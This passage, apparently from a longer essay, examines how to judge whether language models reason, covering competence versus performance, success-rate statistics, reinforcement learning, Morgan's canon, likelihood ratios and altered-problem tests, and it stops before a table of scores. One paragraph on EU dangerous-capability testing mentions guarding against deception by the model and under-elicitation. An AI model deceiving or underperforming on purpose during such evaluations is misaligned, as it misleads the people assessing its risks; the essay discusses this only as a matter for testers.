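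Millière and Rathkopf argue that when researchers apply this distinction to language models, they readily suspect that a model succeeded by a shortcut but rarely ask whether it failed for reasons unrelated to the capability being tested.

One example concerns sentences with nested clauses, in which a verb has to agree with a distant noun. Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled the hardest sentences better than language models. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received no examples of the task. When Lampinen put a few examples into the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

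Too little computation can also hide competence. An experimental model called Huginn can process its internal state repeatedly before it writes anything, and researchers can set the number of repetitions. It had to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who tried to make lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, but had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few repetitions, the model favoured "jars". After more, it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks", although its weights and the sentence were the same.

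Some critics reply that the second half of the distinction doesn't apply to language models. Katzir (2023), in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, argues that when the models fail at grammar, "it is their competence that is at fault" (quoted in Hu and Levy (2023), *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*). He says that more time can help people recover from a misreading but doesn't help a model. That is true of a single pass through the network, but not of a model that can write a chain of thought. A 2024 talk at UQAM, a university in Montreal, also included the claim that current architectures lack the distinction.

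Hu and Levy read Katzir as saying that a model's weights and input completely determine its next-token probabilities. They reply that these probabilities can contain information that the model fails to use when someone asks for it. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, a researcher can compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" directly, or can quote the phrase and ask the model which word should come next. In tests on six models, the direct comparison generally did as well as asking, or better. So a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model has failed to learn the grammatical rule.

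*Performance and Competence* summarises a different defence of the asymmetry, from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. When a person does one intellectually demanding task well, we can reasonably expect them to do many related tasks well, but we can't expect this of a machine. That is a good reason to be cautious about inferring competence from a model's successes, but it doesn't justify treating every failure as proof of incompetence.

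Still, a defender can always suggest one more distraction that might have caused a failure, and without a test, the claim that the model has a hidden competence is only a guess. In each of Millière and Rathkopf's best examples, researchers tested the explanation by removing the suspected obstacle, and the model then succeeded.

### A system that answers differently each time

Random sampling complicates all these definitions. Harding and Sharadin's test, read literally, requires an output to stay the same when an irrelevant detail changes. But at temperature 1, a model's output may change even when the input stays the same. We therefore have to compare the probabilities of answers before and after the change, as Højer's measure of transformation invariance does, or estimate those probabilities by running the model many times.

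Let *p* be the probability that a model solves a given problem on one try. If the tries are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

and the probability that every try succeeds is *p*ᵏ. Researchers call the first quantity pass@*k*. For the model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries, the probability of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. But someone who guesses blindly at a four-option question has *p* = 0.25, and ten guesses include the right answer with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.94.

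| Chance of success per try | At least one success in 10 tries | Success in all 10 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | practically 0 |
| 0.25 (blind guess among four options) | 0.94 | 0.000001 |
| 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.90 | practically 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | practically 1 | 0.90 |

The significance of a single success therefore depends on how easily a guesser could have achieved it. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks each token at random, with equal probability. UNIFORM could give any answer that a language model gives. That possibility matters for a one-letter answer, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, UNIFORM would produce a particular ten-token sentence only once in 10⁵⁰ tries on average. One correct answer of that length practically rules out blind guessing, though the model could still have memorised it.

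A run of failures puts an upper limit on *p*. If *p* were 3/*k*, the chance of failing *k* times in a row would be about 5%, so after *k* straight failures we can be fairly confident that *p* is below 3/*k*. After 128 failures, the limit is about 0.023. Similarly, *k* successes in a row suggest that *p* is above roughly 1 − 3/*k*, which is 0.97 for 100 successes.

When a model succeeds on some tries and fails on others, the proportion of successes estimates *p*, and we can compare that proportion with the rate for guessing. Someone guessing blindly among four options would get 40 or more right answers in 100 tries less than once in a thousand experiments. But if all 100 tries are at the same question, 40 right answers may only reflect a preference for the letter C. We can measure a model's consistency by repeating one question, but we need different questions to find out whether its answers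 depend on what we ask.

Models with the same average score can also differ greatly in how reliably they solve each problem. Suppose one model always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the rest, while a second solves each problem half the time. Both score 50% on a single try. Given ten tries per problem, the first still solves only half the problems at least once, and the second solves 99.9% of them. If a problem counts only when all ten tries succeed, the first still scores 50% and the second scores 0.1%.

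*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines capability by a model's success rate on an individual problem. It treats the model as incapable if that rate is below 0.023, the limit it derives from 128 failures, and as capable if the rate is at least 0.125, or one expected success in eight tries. It calls problems in between transitional.

These thresholds are practical choices, and they can mislead. A model with *p* = 0.02 would count as incapable, although it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 tries. A model with *p* = 0.125 would count as capable, although it would fail eight times in a row about a third of the time. Blind guessing at a four-option question would also count as a capability. (Wang and colleagues' own problems require exact answers, so guessing is much less of a problem there.)

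By contrast, Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) define a capability by average performance over a range of questions and prompts. The average must be significantly above a baseline and hold up under minor rewording. This excludes a model that succeeds only with one particular phrasing, and one that always gives the same answer. But it sets a low standard of reliability. A model that consistently scores 35% on a large four-option test, where guessing gives 25%, has evidently learned something useful for the test, but few people would say it can solve the problems.

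I think the two definitions are useful for different purposes. A user can estimate from a success rate how many tries a particular problem is likely to take. Stability across questions and wordings is better evidence of a general ability, which the functional account of reasoning requires.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

Much of the dispute over reasoning models depends on these definitions. Reinforcement learning makes models answer correctly more often, but researchers disagree about whether it gives them new abilities or makes them use existing ones more reliably.

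Yue and colleagues argued for the second view in 2025. According to Wang and colleagues, they found that reinforcement learning raised the share of problems that models solved in a few tries but lowered the share they solved at least once in many tries.

For example, suppose a test has two problems, and the original model solves problem A with probability 0.30 and problem B with probability 0.05. Training concentrates the model's attempts on what already worked, so it now solves A with probability 0.95 and never solves B. Its average score on a single try rises from 17.5% to 47.5%. But with 100 tries per problem, the original model almost always solves both at least once, while the trained model solves only A.

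Wang and colleagues accept that this can happen but argue that reinforcement learning can also create abilities. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each step right with probability 0.3. If the steps are independent, it solves the problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024, and 128 tries will probably all fail. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.7, it solves the problem with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. By Wang and colleagues' thresholds, the model has gone from incapable to capable without learning any new kind of step.

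They tested this on invented systems of algebra, one based on knitting and another on the Rubik's Cube, so that models couldn't have memorised the answers. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations, then set them problems with two to five operations. Some problems went from practically unsolvable to solvable. Success rates on whole problems correlated with the product of the success rates for their steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Training also made the models worse at some problems, including some that took only one step.

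Balasubramanian and colleagues provide evidence for the other side. They compared the internal activity of a small Qwen model before and after its later training, and recorded the average difference as a list of numbers for each layer. They converted this difference to fit a larger Qwen model that had only been through pretraining, and added it to that model's internal activity as it answered questions. The larger model's score on a mathematics test rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, with no change to its weights. The version that had been through the usual later training scored 67.8%.

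The added numbers were the same for every question, so they can't have contained the solutions. The larger model must already have been able to do most of the work of solving the problems, and adding the numbers made it do so more often. But it already solved 61% of the problems without them, so we can learn little from this experiment about problems that a model almost never solves.

The disagreement is partly about how many tries to allow. At *p* = 0.0024, a model has about a 91% chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries. Someone willing to run it that often could say it had the ability before training, while someone who stops at 128 tries could say it didn't. This ambiguity disappears for longer problems. If a problem has 20 steps and the model has a 0.3 probability of getting each one right, a success would take about 29 billion tries on average. If training raises that probability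 to 0.95, the model solves the problem about 36% of the time. I would call that a new ability to solve the whole problem, even though the model could already take each step.

### Absent, latent and reliable abilities

Balasubramanian and colleagues call an ability latent if prompting or an intervention like theirs can bring it out, and absent if the model needs further training to gain it. We also say that a model reliably exhibits an ability if it usually succeeds under stated, ordinary conditions. Huginn completed the sentence about glow sticks when it had enough repetitions, so its ability to do so was latent when it had too few.

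Harding and Sharadin count a model with different weights as a different model, so a model doesn't have a latent ability just because some other set of weights would produce it. But they allow that if a very small amount of further training is enough to produce the ability, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had it.

We also have to limit what a prompt may contain. Gemini 1.5 Pro could in principle carry out any computation given the right program as text, but it would be absurd to conclude that every computable skill was latent in it. Harding and Sharadin exclude the simplest cases, such as a prompt that already contains the answer, by requiring that the model be trying to do the task, not just repeating what it was told. There is no sharp boundary for longer instructions, which range from a hint to work step by step, which leaves nearly all the work to the model,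 to a complete recipe that the model only has to execute.

### The model and the system around it

Harding and Sharadin, like Shanahan, distinguish the model, in the strict sense of a function, from the system around it. The sampling procedure and its temperature are background conditions, like the lighting in the room where Kevin inspects vases. If an operator raised the temperature without limit, every token would become equally probable and the model's output would be as useless as UNIFORM's. On this view, the random sampling would spoil the model's performance without removing its abilities, because the same function would succeed at a lower temperature.

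Harding and Sharadin consider this boundary largely a convention. If everyone always used a model with the same additions, it would make sense to treat those additions as part of it. They also suggest that when a program combines many calls to a model in a complicated way, we should treat the combination as a new model.

Language models are now commonly combined with other programs. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, a program that writes prompts, calls tools and stores information. It compares the stored information to a notebook, which some philosophers count as part of a person's thinking if she consults it reliably. In one of its examples, models failed to coordinate in the card game Hanabi until researchers added explicit steps for reasoning and verification. The system with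 these steps could play reasonably well, but it doesn't follow that the models could do so without them.

Likewise, Meyerson and colleagues' system could complete the twenty-disk Towers of Hanoi, while each call to the model only had to supply one move. Adding components to a model can also remove abilities from the system. If a filter blocks all the hate speech a model writes, the system can't produce any, but the model still can.

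A model that rarely solves a problem can be part of a system that solves it reliably, if the system can check the answers. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries and a program can recognise a correct solution, 459 tries are enough for a 99% chance of finding one. Without the program, the model's success rate is still 1%, but a user has hundreds of answers and can't tell which is right. The program only checks solutions, so the model still has to produce them. A calculator contributes more, because it works out the answer itself. If a model passes a multiplication to a calculator, the system can multiply, but the result only shows that the model can recognise when to use a calculator and what to enter.

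## Who has to show what, and how much a test result proves

People who disagree about whether language models reason may be defending any of four claims:

1. No system that writes by sampling tokens can reason.
2. Such a system could reason.
3. This model reasons.
4. This model does not reason.

The first claim covers every possible set of weights, so anyone who makes it needs an argument that rules them all out. A long list of failures by existing models isn't enough, because the next model might succeed. The argument from random sampling would have ruled them all out, but it relied on a false premise.

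One possible example is enough to prove the second claim. A transformer with suitable weights could write out the steps of an automated theorem prover, which is reasoning on the process account, though not on the agent account. This doesn't show whether any actual model reasons. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's planning task, for instance, networks that were capable of finding the path still ended up guessing.

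The third and fourth claims need evidence about a specific model, with its settings and tools, on a specific kind of problem. They contradict each other only if they are about the same model, settings, tools and kind of problem, since a model might reason about family trees but not about chess.

A failure to establish the third claim doesn't establish the fourth. If a researcher learns that the answers to her test had leaked into a model's training data, she can no longer use its score as evidence that it reasons, but the leak isn't evidence that it doesn't. A poor score isn't conclusive either, because a competent system can perform badly. Schweinfurth and Frommen stress in *Beyond the null* that, in science generally, negative findings can be true or false just as positive ones can.

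### Morgan's canon and its critics

When the evidence doesn't decide between the third and fourth claims, some people think we should presume the fourth. Animal psychologists have argued about a similar presumption for more than a century. In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed the rule now called Morgan's canon, that we shouldn't explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. His dog, for example, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. It had first lifted the latch by accident and then learned to repeat the movement, though an observer might have thought it understood latches.

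In *Against Morgan's Canon*, Fitzpatrick distinguishes four readings of the rule. The strictest forbids mental explanations of animal behaviour altogether, and the mildest is only a reminder to students of past mistakes such as Clever Hans. The "conservative" and "restraining" readings lie in between. Suppose either reasoning or a shortcut would explain a model's success on a puzzle. On the conservative reading, we should conclude that the model used the shortcut. On the restraining reading, we should only avoid crediting it with reasoning until we have ruled the shortcut out.

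Fitzpatrick rejects both. He says one result of the conservative reading is "armchair denialism", in which a critic can deny an ability merely by thinking of another explanation. Karl von Frisch discovered the dance language of honeybees, but for decades there was a simpler explanation of how they found food, which was that they followed the scent of returning bees. Fitzpatrick suspects that von Frisch would never have made his discovery if he had accepted that explanation.

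The restraining reading is more reasonable, but it requires evidence only for higher explanations. Psychologists once assumed that conditioning explained all animal behaviour, and Fitzpatrick argues that they had no direct evidence for this either. He proposes a rule he calls Evidentialism, under which we shouldn't endorse any explanation, higher or lower, unless the evidence gives us a reason to prefer it to its rivals.

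Morgan himself wrote that simplicity was no necessary criterion of truth, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, although defenders of his canon often say that it favours simpler explanations. It is also often unclear which explanation is simpler. Looking up a sum in a table takes no reasoning, but a table of every sum of two eight-digit numbers would be vastly larger than a method for adding them. Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, estimates that the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 is 30 to 100 times smaller than its training text. The model can't have stored all of that text, but it could have memorised many individual test questions.

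In *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) defend the logic of Morgan's argument without endorsing the canon. Morgan assumed that any animal with a higher faculty also has the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. So if the lower faculty already produces a behaviour, that behaviour gives no reason to think a higher one evolved. One could try to adapt the argument to language models, since training also favours whatever improves a network's results. But a general method may improve results on thousands of problems at once, and a shortcut that explains success on one of them may not explain success on the others.

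A limited version of the canon is easier to defend. The encyclopedia suggests ruling out a simple process first when there is evidence that the species has it. Researchers know that language models learn surface cues, so it makes sense to check whether a model relied on them before crediting it with reasoning, though the check may find that it didn't.

### The presumption applied to language models

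*An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) adopts a strong presumption against mental abilities in language models. It argues that because we know exactly how people built these systems, "it will take extraordinary evidence" to show that they contain any cognitive processes. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, reply that people who call the models "just next-token predictors" also need to justify their claim.

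In a thought experiment, Gilestro supposes that scientists recover one of today's models from an alien probe, with the same behaviour and internal workings but no record of its training. He expects that many people would consider it more likely to be intelligent than the actual model. He accepts that a model's training history is evidence, since it gives us reason to expect a certain kind of system. The question is how much weight that evidence should keep once we can test the model and examine its internal workings.

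Equal standards don't require starting from even odds, but each starting point needs its own reason. Fitzpatrick allows that a fruit fly's tiny brain is a good reason to doubt that the fly can think about its own thoughts. Similarly, one might reasonably expect less from a small network trained only to fill in missing words than from a large one trained on problems with checkable answers.

Equal standards also apply to methods. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model's solution can't be general if it differs from the human one. A network that can reliably add any two numbers has a general method, even if a schoolchild would add them differently.

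### Claims that no result could refute

A standard is of little use unless both sides can say which results would change their minds. Mossel (2026) argues in *The Refutability Gap* that many recent claims about AI reasoning fail this requirement, appealing to the philosopher Karl Popper's principle that a scientific statement must be refutable by evidence.

Suppose a company announces that its model has discovered a theorem. Mossel describes several obstacles to checking whether the model reasoned its way there:

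- Outsiders can't search the training data, which may contain the theorem in different words or another language.
- The company may update the model before anyone can repeat the experiment.
- Without the full transcript, nobody can tell how much the user contributed.
- Without a record of failed attempts, or an estimate of what the same researchers could have done without AI, nobody can tell how impressive the success is.

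In a June 2026 revision, *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, Mossel adds that the same output is evidence of plagiarism if the training data contain a near-duplicate and evidence of reasoning if they don't. Mossel therefore wants developers to publish the training code, the training data in searchable form, the model itself and the transcript. IBM has published the first three for its Granite models, but no major commercial model comes with its training data.

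Mossel's argument is strongest for single discoveries by closed models. It has less force against a claim such as "this model will solve at least 80% of the puzzles that a program generates tomorrow", which an outsider could refute without seeing any training data. The search for near-duplicates is also less decisive than Mossel suggests, because a model might work out a result that also appears in its training data, as a student might rediscover a published proof, and it might reach an unpublished result by a shortcut.

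Critics who reply that a model may have seen similar examples in training should meet the same demand. Their reply may well be right for a particular test, and it can be refuted if they say what counts as similar. If copying explains a model's success, the model should do worse on problems that people wrote after its training ended or that a program generated at random. If it does just as well and the critic answers that these problems must also resemble something in the data, then no result could count against the reply. It would have the same fault that Mossel finds in the claims about reasoning.

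Gilestro distinguishes ordinary checks for contamination from this blanket dismissal, and objects that the dismissal would also discredit human mathematicians, who learn by working through similar problems. The comparison is imperfect because models train on trillions of words, far more than any mathematician reads, so a model is much more likely to have seen a given problem before. Contamination checks therefore matter more for models, but we can't assume their results in advance.

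Some institutions are trying to make such checks routine. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a programme at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests models on blind datasets in a sealed environment. The programme begins with image analysis, so it won't immediately settle disputes about reasoning in text.

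Gilestro also challenges sceptics to say in advance what result would change their minds. It must come from a test that someone could run, and they must be willing to accept the same result as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal. People who believe that models reason should accept a similar challenge, because blaming every failure on a bad prompt or too few tokens makes their belief impossible to refute.

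### Likelihood ratios

A test result supports the claim that a model reasons if the result is more likely when the model reasons than when it doesn't. We can measure the support with a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = *P*(result | the model reasons) / *P*(result | the model uses shortcuts)

Here *P*(A | B) means the probability of A if B is true. By Bayes' rule, we multiply the odds we gave the claim beforehand by this ratio to get the odds we should give it afterwards. (For simplicity, the calculation treats reasoning and shortcuts as the only two possibilities, although a real model may mix them.)

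The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose we start with even odds, a probability of 0.5, that a model reasons about a certain kind of problem. It then passes a test made up of well-known exercises. A model that reasons would pass with probability 0.9, but one that uses shortcuts would pass with probability 0.8, because it has seen many such exercises. The ratio of these two probabilities is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. The odds therefore rise from 1 to 1.125, and the probability that the model reasons rises to 1.125/2.125, or about 0.53.

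Suppose instead that the test had been altered well, so that it kept the logic of the exercises but changed the details a shortcut would rely on. A model that reasons might pass it with probability 0.8, and one that uses shortcuts with probability 0.2. The ratio is now 4, so a pass raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.80.

| Test | Chance of passing if it reasons | Chance of passing if it uses shortcuts | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
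|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Well altered | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Well altered, with too few tokens allowed | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

A failure on the familiar test is much stronger evidence against reasoning than a pass is for it. Failing is unlikely whether the model reasons or uses shortcuts, but it is twice as likely if the model uses shortcuts.

In the last row, the model must answer within a token limit that halves its chance of passing under either hypothesis. A pass is as strong evidence as before, because the ratio is still 4. But a failure is now weak evidence, since even a model that reasons would fail 60% of the time. A failure is strong evidence against an ability only if a system with that ability would probably have passed.

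### When success counts for nothing

Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, points out that it breaks the rules of probability to count a model's failures as evidence against an ability but not its successes as evidence for it, as some sceptics do. Suppose we start at even odds that the model has the ability. We should expect it to pass the familiar test 85% of the time, which would raise our belief to 0.53, and to fail 15% of the time, which would lower it to 0.33. The weighted average of these is 0.5, the same as our starting belief. If failures could lower our belief but successes could never raise it, the average would be below 0.5, so our belief should have been lower before the test.

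Rushing thinks that critics such as Bender and Koller have a subtler rule in mind. Under this rule, success alone is no evidence of an ability like understanding language, but it becomes evidence once we know that the system has some further feature, such as a connection between its words and the world. Rushing states the rule as four conditions on probabilities and proves that they have an absurd consequence. The conditions imply that success makes the ability more likely both among systems that have the feature and among systems that lack it, yet leaves the overall probability of the ability unchanged. This is possible only if success makes the feature itself less likely. Failure would then make the feature more likely, so if a rubbish bin failed to answer our questions, we would have to become more confident that its words were connected to the world.

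A critic could instead claim only that success is weak evidence. Rushing objects that this either leads to the same absurdity or implies that sophisticated behaviour is common among systems without the ability. But the second option isn't absurd for language models. On familiar tests, sophisticated answers may be common among models that use shortcuts, which is why the ratio in the example is only 1.125. The critic would be wrong to assume that the ratio is this low for every test, because there are tests that models using shortcuts rarely pass.

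### Estimating the ratio

The hardest number to estimate is the chance that a shortcut would pass the test. One way to estimate it is to build programs that use shortcuts and give them the same test. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) does this with simple pattern-matching programs, which it calls foils. It also calculates how an ideal reasoner would do.

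In one of its tasks, the solver sees a program's output one symbol at a time and has to infer which of eight possible inputs produced it. At first all eight are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 3 bits. As more output appears, the ideal reasoner's uncertainty falls to about 1.3 bits, roughly equivalent to having two or three equally likely inputs left. A foil that ignores the output gets further and further from this ideal. Another, which greedily looks for matches, improves but never reaches it. A language model that stayed close to the ideal would therefore be doing something neither foil can do.

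But this excludes only the shortcuts the designers thought of, and a network may learn others. The chance that a foil passes is best treated as a minimum for the chance that some shortcut would pass.

### Results that share a flaw

If several results are independent under each hypothesis, we can multiply their ratios. Two passes on separate well-altered tests give a ratio of 4 × 4 = 16, which raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.94. Even someone who started at 0.01 would reach 0.72 after four passes. Enough fairly ordinary evidence can therefore overcome a strong presumption against reasoning, unless the starting probability is exactly zero, which no evidence can change.

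Ten independent passes would give a ratio of more than a million. But suppose one team made all ten tests from the same template, and a shortcut that works on one works on all of them. If either kind of model would pass all ten or none, ten passes are no stronger evidence than one, and the ratio is still 4.

Even a small chance that tests share a flaw limits how much evidence any number of them can provide. Suppose a model without the ability has a 5% chance of passing the whole set, perhaps because the answers leaked. A model with the ability has at most a 100% chance, so it is at most 20 times as likely to pass. Someone who starts at even odds that a model has the ability should therefore end up no more than about 95% confident, however many tests of this kind it passes. Greater confidence requires a test that doesn't share the flaw.

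Questions within a single test can also share a flaw. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that most of the 29 models it tested favoured either "yes" or "no" regardless of the question, and that only nine met its minimum standard for competence. A model that always answers "yes" would get every valid inference right. Adding more valid inferences to the test would therefore provide almost no further evidence of competence, but including a few invalid ones would reveal the bias.

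The same caution applies to failures. If a model fails ten tests because the same token limit cut off its answers, those failures are closer to one result than to ten.

### The cost of being wrong

Psychologists who defend a presumption against animal minds sometimes argue that a false positive is worse than a false negative. Andrews and Huss (2014), in *Anthropomorphism, anthropectomy, and the null hypothesis*, argue that this preference cannot justify worrying more about crediting animals with too much than with too little. A false positive means wrongly rejecting whatever hypothesis the researcher chose as the default, so researchers can't defend that choice by saying that false positives are worse.

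The cost of an error does matter when someone has to act. It determines how confident they need to be, although it doesn't change what the evidence shows. Suppose that relying on an ability the model lacks would cost *C*₁, and that failing to use an ability it has would cost *C*₂. On average, relying on the model is worthwhile only if the probability that it has the ability is greater than

*C*₁ / (*C*₁ + *C*₂)

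A company might want to sell a hospital a model that works out whether a patient's drugs are safe together. If relying on an incompetent model would be nine times as bad as passing up a competent one, the hospital needs a probability above 0.9 that the model is competent. With the illustrative numbers, one pass on a well-altered test gives only 0.80, but two independent passes give 0.94. The seller profits from the claim and wants the hospital to take the risk, so the seller should supply this evidence.

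A developer who calls a model safe because it can't plan a cyberattack has to show that it lacks that ability. If wrongly dropping precautions would be 99 times as bad as keeping them unnecessarily, the probability that the model has the ability must be below 0.01 before the developer drops them. One failure on the well-altered test lowers that probability from 0.5 to only 0.20. Three independent failures lower it to about 0.015, so the developer needs four. If the evidence leaves the probability of an ability at 0.5, the seller can't advertise that ability and the developer can't rule it out.

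The seller and the developer also need to count successes differently, because a hospital relies on every answer, while an attacker who can recognise a working plan needs only one success in many attempts.

The EU already asks developers to look hard for dangerous abilities before concluding that a model lacks them. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risks. Developers who sign the code accept that they will often need state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule the risk out. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test these models.

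The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the code's requirements for drawing out a model's abilities. Testers must minimise under-elicitation, which means getting less out of a model than it can do, and guard against deception by the model. They must also match the efforts a potential misuser could manage, for example by allowing more computation, supplying tools, improving the prompts or training the model further. These measures raise the chance that a model with the ability would pass, so a failure becomes stronger evidence that the ability is absent. They also reduce the risk that one weak prompt explains every failure.

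The code is voluntary, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026.

Guidance for people who buy models concentrates on measurement. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sought comments on a draft until March 2026, NIST acknowledged that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. NIST's AI 800-3, meant partly for buyers, proposes a statistical method for measuring the uncertainty in a model's score and applies it to results from 22 models. Best-practice guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, excludes the interpretation of results from its scope.

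A hospital that followed such guidance could know a model's score precisely without knowing how well a shortcut would have scored. If the test were like the familiar one in the example, narrowing the margin of error would not raise the ratio above 1.125.

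## Evidence from altered problems

In 1904 a German horse named Clever Hans was famous for tapping out the answers to sums with a hoof. He could apparently also read a clock, recognise playing cards and name the composer of a piece of music. Many people suspected that his trainer was signalling to him, but Hans also answered correctly when the trainer was away, and a board of investigators concluded that his abilities were genuine.

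The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then changed two things that have nothing to do with arithmetic. He had people ask questions whose answers they didn't know, and he hid the questioner's face from the horse. Hans failed both tests. Pfungst concluded in 1907 that Hans couldn't calculate but stopped tapping when he saw small changes in the questioner's expression. People made these changes without meaning to, and Pfungst couldn't suppress his own even when he tried.

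Researchers test language models in a similar way, using the two kinds of change that Harding and Sharadin propose. Some changes should affect the answer, such as new numbers in a school problem, and others shouldn't, such as new names. But the test separates reasoning from shortcuts only if the changes don't also make the problem harder or vaguer. Critics of the best-known studies mostly argue that the changes did.

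### Six principles for testing

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2026), in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, tells the story of Clever Hans as a lesson for AI researchers. (She is not the Mitchell who co-wrote the stochastic parrots paper.) She thinks they should borrow methods from psychologists who study animals and babies, and she proposes six principles:

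1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human qualities in what you study. A monkey that seems to smile is terrified.
2. Doubt your own hypothesis as well as other people's, and run control experiments for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour.
3. Vary the test items to find out whether the ability is robust and general.
4. Ask how the system gets its answers.
5. Distinguish performance from competence.
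6. Study the errors, and welcome negative results.

Following the second principle can take years. In 2007 researchers reported that babies prefer a puppet that helps another puppet up a hill to one that pushes it down. In 2012 a second team noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top in the helping scenes, and found that babies preferred whichever puppet appeared in the scenes with bouncing. The original study's first author replied in 2015 that the second team's scenes may have hidden the climber's goal. In 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no preference for the helper. Melanie Mitchell considers such exchanges essential and says they are rare in AI.

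A language model can answer a test question correctly without having the ability being tested. The test may have leaked into its training data, which is called contamination and seems to happen fairly often. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati describes another possibility, "approximate retrieval", in which a model pieces together an answer from similar questions without having seen the exact one. A test may also contain unintended cues to the answers, like the ones BERT used.

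Melanie Mitchell and Martha Lewis altered some analogy puzzles on which GPT-3, a model from 2020, had matched or beaten people. In a typical puzzle, *abc* changes to *abd*, and the solver has to work out what *pqrs* changes to. Mitchell and Lewis made up new alphabets by rearranging some letters or replacing letters with symbols. In an alphabet where *e* comes straight after *c*, *abc* should change to *abe*. GPT-3 and several later GPT models did much worse on the altered puzzles. People did about as well as before, so the models' errors can't be explained by the puzzles becoming hard for everyone.

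A model's errors can also show the influence of its training. *Embers of autoregression*, which Mitchell cites under her sixth principle, found that GPT-4 made more mistakes when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text, even if the task was otherwise equivalent. A system that depended only on the logic of the task would not show this difference.

### Fresh problems for GPT-4

New problems are the simplest protection against contamination. Arkoudas (2023), in *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, made up most of his 21 test problems and altered the familiar ones to make them harder to recognise. OpenAI had checked its tests for contamination by searching the training data for three random 50-character pieces of each question. Arkoudas objects that such a search can't detect the same problem in different words.

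Arkoudas doesn't think anyone can settle from first principles whether language models reason. He finds it implausible that a language model could reason as well as a trained engineer, partly because people don't seem to solve problems by predicting tokens. But he distinguishes how a system produces solutions from which solutions it produces. Researchers therefore have to test each system.

GPT-4 solved none of Arkoudas's 21 problems. It multiplied 1,405 by 1,421 and got 1,996,025 instead of 1,996,505. It counted 28 negation signs in a row of 27, and 50 and 54 on other attempts. Arkoudas told it that Mable had a heart rate of 75 at 9 a.m., had normal blood pressure at 7 p.m. and died at 11 p.m., and asked whether she was alive at noon. GPT-4 answered that it was impossible to say.

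He also asked GPT-4 for an example in which everything that is P is also Q, and some particular thing is P but not Q. No such example can exist. GPT-4 offered several supposed examples, then said there might not be one, and then gave a "proof" that one exists.

Arkoudas argues that these are failures of competence. A tired person makes slips and promptly corrects them, but GPT-4 kept making basic mistakes under repeated questioning. Arkoudas would conclude that a person who did this lacked concepts such as logical consequence, however well they did on other occasions.

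The test was small, and Arkoudas chose the problems. By the 3/*k* rule for a run of failures, 21 failures suggest that GPT-4 would have solved fewer than about 14% of problems of this kind, but they don't show how it would do on other kinds. The counting problem is also a poor test of logic, because one token can contain several characters and the model may never have received the signs one by one. The questions about Mable and about P and Q don't have this weakness.

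Arkoudas limits his conclusion to GPT-4, which is more than three years old and predates models trained to write long chains of thought. His problems have been public since August 2023, so a newer model that solves them may have been trained on his explanations. New problems with the same logic would be a better test of current models.

### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, used a larger and more systematic set of alterations. They started from GSM8K, a popular collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems that need only the four basic operations. They turned 100 of the problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers, and used a program to generate 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models, all now old. They couldn't control the settings of OpenAI's o1 models, but with the others they always took the most probable token,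 so random sampling can't explain those models' errors.

They also made some problems harder by adding conditions. For example, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. In a harder version, the price falls again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which makes the cost $24. A still harder version adds a 25% discount on bills above $10, which brings it down to $18. A further set of problems contained a clause that looked relevant but wasn't. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

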